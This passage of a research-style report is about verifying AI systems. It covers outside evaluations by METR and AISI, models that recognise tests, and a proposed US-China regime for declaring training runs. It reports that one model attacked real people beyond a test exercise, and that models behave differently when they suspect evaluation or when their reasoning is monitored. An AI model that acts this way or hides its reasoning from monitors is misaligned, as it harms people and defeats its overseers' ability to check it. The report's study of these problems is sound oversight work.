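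Equal scores are weaker evidence that the tested model and the one customers use are the same than unequal scores are that they differ. The developer may have changed something that the questions do not test. It might also recognise the evaluator's account and send the evaluator's questions to the tested model while giving everyone else a different one. The evaluator can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts, for the same reason that treaty engineers recommend a blind buy of commercial software.

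A monitor with protected access to the weights can do better by feeding recorded answers back through the model, as Karvonen and colleagues did. But the answers customers receive provide no evidence about a model that the developer uses only inside the company. For international agreements, Scher and Thiergart add that intelligence agencies could look for signs that a country is using far more capable models than the one it submitted for testing. They expect this to work poorly for models used in AI research or cyberattacks, because these uses leave few visible traces.

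### What outside evaluators received in 2026

METR tested three of Anthropic's models between June and November 2026 through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model on servers the developer controls. API access alone does not show which weights produce the responses, so METR had to take Anthropic's word for it.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the results to set a limit, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. METR therefore relied partly on other evidence, including a small amount of information from Anthropic, to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

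METR relied more heavily on Anthropic when it assessed the next model, Mythos 5.1. It drew mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR's own tests played a supporting part. It had access to the model for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. For Mythos 5.2, METR again combined API access with information from Anthropic. Anthropic did not pay for either assessment, but it could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR later published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information.

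AISI has also run its own tests, with more control over the conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Mythos 5 in which AISI switched on internet access and ran the model without the cyber safeguards used in general releases. Testers turn safeguards off to see what the model itself can do, so the results do not predict what an ordinary customer could do with Fable. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default. It has also noted that the simulated networks Mythos Preview attacked had no defenders or security monitoring, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

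Outside scrutiny can also help a developer find gaps in its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three intrusions into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth intrusion. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other case of similar severity. This is reassuring if the search worked, but Anthropic chose the transcripts and used its own model for the review.

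Most of this work would probably rank in the lower half of the four levels of assurance that AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, has proposed. METR took the 212 scores largely on trust, which belongs at the lowest level, and samples of transcripts belong at the second-lowest.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working in the developer's offices could see things that an API hides, such as which weights the staff loaded, which safeguards they switched off and how many runs they discarded. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could watch or carry out tests alongside the developer's researchers if nobody trusts the hardware enough for a protected test. The developer would then have to reveal secrets that the inspectors could remember. The inspectors would also still rely on what the developer's computers displayed, so their presence would protect better against the developer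 reporting only selected runs than against a rigged machine. For rival states, Scher and Thiergart imagine a jointly built AI system that would conduct the tests and report only the results, though both sides would first have to trust that system.

The voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House in September 2026 requires an outside auditor but does not make clear how much that auditor will see. OpenAI had already promised to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company. That promise came up in a dispute the following month, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

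In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. This was the background to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust, said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details.

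The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the company said it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged it to keep its promise about outside monitors.

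Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. A company needs rules on confidential material, and an employee could break one while doing useful safety work. But whoever was at fault in this case, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less. A written agreement between the company and the evaluator could state in advance what staff may share and through which channel, so that employees would not have to interpret the rules themselves when talking to METR.

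### A model that recognises the test

All the remedies so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which is doubtful for recent models. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure comes from UK AISI's work for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网科技 also reports it.

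The 96 per cent is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, and does not show whether this changed its behaviour. Anthropic's own tests examine that effect more directly. Its investigators examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript for signs that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts reached the threshold, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

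A calculation with invented rates shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model deceives its users in 10 per cent of tasks that it takes to be real, but in only 0.5 per cent of those that it takes to be tests. If it takes 96 per cent of the test runs to be tests, the evaluator will measure

0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 10% = 0.88%,

less than a tenth of the rate in real use. The hash would confirm that this was the right model, and the signed record would confirm that the right program had asked the right questions. A zero-knowledge proof would establish that the answers followed from the weights. The evaluator could repeat the whole test and get 0.88 per cent again. More runs would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

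A model may learn during training to tell tests from real work, without anyone at the company intending it. An honest developer is therefore as likely to be misled as its auditor, and has the same reason to want a solution. Arms control has no close parallel. A warhead gives off the same radiation whoever is watching. A detector can be doctored to behave well under test, but somebody has to build the hidden switch, and the monitor can hope to find it.

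One possible solution is to make tests harder to tell from real work, but UK AISI has found this difficult. In its study of whether models would sabotage research, every model tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked to. Models may not consider the difference unless asked, but the institute still regarded their ability to tell as an important limitation.

Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote at one point that evaluators were reading its reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student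 about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. Models could therefore increasingly suspect a test without leaving any written sign of it.

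Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as simulations. Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident and found that the model often reasoned that these people were part of the simulation. Its reasons were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

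Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret, because a model may behave well only because its input looks like a test. Comparing its behaviour in tests and in real use would show the size of any difference, but most records of real use are in the developer's logs.

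## A US-China agreement to declare large training runs

An auditor who checks one company can ask for a list of its data centres and compare its logs with a cloud provider's bill or a power company's meter. Two rival governments would each have to check the other's whole country, including any data centres missing from its list. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws on nuclear arms control to work out what this would take, using an imagined agreement between the United States and China as the reference case.

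### Advance warning of a training run

In the reference case, each state must declare in advance any training run that will use more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. Neither may carry out such a run without declaring it and accepting monitoring. The agreement does not cap the size of runs, so both states can go on developing AI as fast as they like, but each gets warning of what the other is building. It would work roughly as follows:

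1. National laws oblige AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records.
2. A technical secretariat, run jointly by the two states, receives a narrow set of these records.
3. The secretariat compares them with chip inventories and other evidence.
4. If the evidence suggests a violation, it asks for access to the site on agreed terms.
5. The states have already settled what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

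The secretariat has to work quickly, because nobody can take back a finished model once the host has copied it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious run, and graduated penalties such as extra inspections or loss of market access.

Both states must also want the warning. If the state leading in AI expects its temporary lead to become permanent, it has good reason to keep its runs secret. Daley assumes a mutually acceptable bargain exists and does not try to prove it.

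The threshold will also become a poorer guide to capability. As training becomes more efficient, a run below the threshold may produce the kind of model the agreement was meant to reveal. Models can also gain abilities by using more computation when they answer questions, without a new training run. Daley still considers it reasonable to monitor training computation in the near term, because large runs need many chips and a lot of power and coordination.

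### Evidence from the host and from outside

| Evidence | Main source | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of chips and sites | Host | Chips the host never listed |
| Records of chip use | Host | False entries, or work done elsewhere |
| Satellite images, including infrared | Outside | A data centre underground or disguised as something else |
| Power use | Meters on site; visible power lines and heat from outside | Rigged meters, or a site that shares power with a factory |
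| Trade and suppliers' records | Exporters and foreign suppliers | Smuggling, or chips made in the host country |
| Informants and intercepted messages | Outside | A small, closely watched staff |

A government can alter some evidence that is independent of the developer. A power company's meter readings are a useful check on an AI developer, but the host government could order the power company to change them. It could also order a domestic cloud provider to change its records.

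The outside evidence is harder for the host to control, but it is less detailed. A satellite photo can show a large building with its own substation, but not which model the chips inside are training. To learn that, the secretariat needs the host's records or a device on the host's premises.

### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues divide the monitor's work into four tasks. The monitor has to establish that declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs met the rules, that declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. A "layer" is a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, perform all four tasks without help from another layer. They describe six:

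| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they used | Some features exist, but a host could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips for comparison with the declared job | Taps and methods of analysis still need development |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips did, and trusted chips repeat samples of it | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
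| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Ready to set up; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Established practice; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use; effectiveness uncertain |

Baker and colleagues expected the three layers that rely mainly on people to provide some assurance with little preparation. They thought a host could probably get around the technical layers until engineers made substantial progress. They also found that most of the research problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Replacing insecure chips could also be very expensive, since 4 million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

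Some of the work has since begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its pilot system for repeating AI calculations, which combines network taps with the method of Karvonen and colleagues and runs on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is a hardware company with a stake in the field, and one rack is a very small test for a system that would have to cover two countries.

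### How one layer covers for another

The layers reinforce one another because cheating requires people who could expose it. To defeat the security features in its chips, a host might need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to tamper with the chips or factory staff to swap a design. Any of them could tell a foreign agency or an inspector. Hiding a data centre from satellites by building it underwater might mean hiring one of the few companies that have done this before, whose employees could also report it.

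A calculation with an invented rate shows how much the number of people matters. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of 287 does so is

1 − 0.99^287, or about 94 per cent.

With 20 people, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent. If the host punishes leaks so harshly that each person's chance of leaking falls to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a leak among 287 people is only 25 per cent. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people a developer needs, though a hidden data centre would still need someone to build and maintain it.

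A small, loyal staff could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants at the same time, so these methods are less independent than they appear. Technical monitoring would fail for different reasons, so it is a better backup than another method that relies on the same people.

Doing one verification task well does not make up for doing another badly. Suppose three independent methods each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a false record from a declared site. Together they catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. But if the monitor has only a 30 per cent chance of finding an undeclared site, a host that wants to cheat will build one and face that lower risk of detection.

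### Two per cent of the chips

Even authentic records from declared data centres cannot show what is happening in an undeclared one. The monitor can only estimate how many chips the host has and subtract those it can account for.

Suppose a state has 2 million advanced chips. Perfect records from its declared data centres account for 1.96 million of them. The remaining 40,000, or 2 per cent, may have burned out or be lying in a warehouse. But they may also be working together in an undeclared data centre. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 can manage during training, the time they need for a run of 10^26 operations is

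10^26 / (40,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

California's SB 53 applies to training runs above this size. The missing chips could complete such a run in about 289 days if they made up 0.5 per cent of the total, or in 29 days if they made up 5 per cent. Halving the computation needed to train a given model would also halve these times, so a gap that seems harmless when the agreement begins may not stay harmless.

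The monitor can discover missing chips fairly easily if they were once on a register. It can choose serial numbers at random and ask the host to produce each chip, working or broken. If 2 per cent of the chips are missing, 150 requests have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from the time they leave the factory until they are destroyed, though they expect difficulty with chips already in use.

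Chips that never entered the register are a harder problem, because the monitor cannot select a serial number it does not have. Tavenner cites an estimate that 450,000 chips were smuggled into China. At the speed assumed above, that many chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in under a week. Foreign trade records also omit chips that China makes for itself, so an American monitor would need reliable figures from Chinese factories. A Chinese monitor would need similar figures for American companies' purchases.

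A host could also divide its cheating between declared and undeclared sites. In the example, it might put 20,000 chips in a hidden data centre and disguise 1 per cent of the work at declared sites, which is equivalent to another 19,600 chips. Each amount might look tolerable by itself, but together they could exceed the overall limit. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each at half the overall limit.

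To look for hidden sites, inspectors could visit suspicious buildings identified by satellites or informants. They could also borrow an IAEA practice and examine the design of declared data centres during construction to check for secret rooms. Neither method would reliably find a well-hidden site, and Baker and colleagues treat both as supplements to the six layers.

### Three inspections or seven

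No monitor could reduce the unexplained share to zero, so the two governments would have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to do this in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The ban required on-site inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

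The difference between three and seven inspections looks small in a hypothetical example. Suppose there were 50 ambiguous signals a year and one came from a test. Three inspections at randomly chosen locations would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Better seismometers would have reduced the number of ambiguous signals, but the governments would still have had to decide what chance of detection was good enough. Daley describes both numbers of inspections as political judgments about acceptable uncertainty. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive verification.

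The parties to an AI agreement would likewise have to decide how large a hidden run they needed to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley warns that opponents can use a real technical weakness to justify an impossible demand. Opponents of a nuclear test ban did this with decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. They assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining risk as unacceptable, while supporters emphasised how hard decoupling would be and what the cheat would lose if caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could use the possibility of hidden data centres to make a similar demand.

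### What access gives away

Governments also resist inspections because they fear espionage. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose argument Daley adopts, use this fear to explain why arms control is rare. A state that lets a rival see enough to confirm compliance may also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and other outside methods are not enough to confirm compliance, and when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.

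Missile silos are relatively easy to verify because they are large, stay in one place and have an obvious purpose. Biological weapons are much harder, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

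A monitor checking whether a training run stayed below the threshold might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the job. From these it could learn how quickly the host country can expand its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading developer trains its models.

### When a better monitor makes agreement harder

Although better technology could let a monitor learn more from less data, Daley argues that it can also lead to demands for more access. Suppose the host agrees to provide signed hourly totals of chip use, and the monitor acquires an AI system that can find traces of a hidden run in them. The same system might also reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, or how often the host's chips fail, so the host insists on monthly totals. A two-week run could now go unnoticed, so the monitor asks to send inspectors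 into the building, where they could learn even more. Politicians who dislike the agreement point to the remaining uncertainty and demand still more access.

Stored data increase the risk to the host, because a rival might extract more from them with the software available in ten years. Cankaya's gateway would reduce this risk, because the original traffic stays with the host.

Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", meaning that the agreement would separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the host verify what the monitor had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley thinks no one has yet shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

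The argument is plausible, but Daley gives no example of an agreement that failed because its instruments had improved. The covers on New START's re-entry vehicles also show that a host can limit what inspectors learn without making their evidence useless. The vicious circle is most likely when the monitor receives large amounts of data it can analyse in new ways, and less likely when it receives one agreed answer. But proving that a yes-or-no answer about a training run is correct is much harder than counting covered objects on a missile.

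### What could be verifiable, and when

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack and colleagues also see the conflict between transparency and security as a central political problem, but they are more optimistic about solving it. They found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under four pessimistic assumptions. These include that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that future treaties may have to cover secret military uses of AI.

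The agreements they consider verifiable today are mostly about cooperation. States that put money or chips into a joint project, for example, can usually see what happens to those resources. Sharing chips or knowledge is also possible if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Rules on the computations inside data centres, which include Daley's reference case, are rated "No" for today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, the prospects improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

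Harack and colleagues disagree with Daley less than it first appears. They think engineers could build a system that protects secrets, while Daley doubts that a working system would determine what governments will accept. Harack and colleagues can cite the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which new verification methods helped make possible. But that example does not show that governments will agree whenever verification improves.

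Five years is also a long time in AI. Daley recommends short rounds of testing in which companies, government agencies and independent scientists measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The Group of Scientific Experts did comparable work for the nuclear test ban before governments agreed on the treaty, but that work took two decades.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to address the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad policy goals into specific, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, examples would be an inspector's visit, a zero-knowledge proof and a monitoring device built into a data centre, respectively.

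The paper also considers how the two countries could do research and development that both trust. Joint development has an obvious advantage over a system that one side designs and the other has to accept. But Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and companies. Their work shows that researchers from both countries can agree on an agenda, which is much less than an agreement between the two governments.

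Outside checks have other support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that the developer need not be the only one to keep tamper-evident records of a model's actions.

### The talks of 2026

Diplomats were working on a much more modest measure. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and not as anything like a treaty. The US kept its export controls on AI chips out of the talks.

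At about the same time, the two governments held their first AI dialogue, even though President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

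Neither government's published wording on AI mentions verification. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for incidents. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which is almost identical but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

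An incident report sent through this channel would therefore be only a declaration, and the other country would have to check it by its own means.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish such guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it closely. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that by 28 November neither side had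 explained how this would work. Reports of the meeting describe no arrangements for verification.

The two leaders also differed in public. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appeared on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and its headline could also describe the Washington summit.

Institutions may also be an obstacle. In July, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that many Chinese agencies have an interest in AI but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Daley's joint secretariat would need an agency with that authority on each side. The Asia Society expected the dialogue to take at least one to two years and to produce a flexible set of arrangements, not a single arms-control treaty.

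### Support for pacing, and the case against it

Some of the pressure for verification comes from inside AI companies. More than 1,300 employees of leading developers have signed an open letter, dated 28 July 2026, that asks the US government to help build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, summarises the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to set its pace would be a good response. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. Preparing them would not commit either government to a slowdown.

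Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI, drafted a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous AI research. Verification matters even more for such an agreement, because a state that obeyed the limits could fall behind one that broke them in secret.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an American critique, opposes AI arms control. A July paper from the same institute (NIPP, 2026) raises two objections. The first is that American companies would mostly obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers broke them. The second is that China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

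The objection about cheating is strongest against an agreement without good verification. If the agreement had good verification, NIPP would also have to show that China could hide a run large enough to matter. China quite possibly could, given the present state of the technical layers. The layers that rely on people may also work less well in China, because employees there would probably take a greater risk than American ones by reporting a violation.

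The claim that China would gain from a slowdown applies to a pause or a cap on training. It is a much weaker objection to Daley's reference case, which would let the United States keep training models as fast as before. The United States would still have to give advance notice of its largest runs, and a government that expected a decisive lead might consider even that too much.

Cankaya argues in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that people see an AI arms race as inevitable partly because they have no robust way to check an agreement. Verification tools could therefore change some people's views, but Cankaya also reports no clear consensus on how much having tested tools would change governments' decisions.
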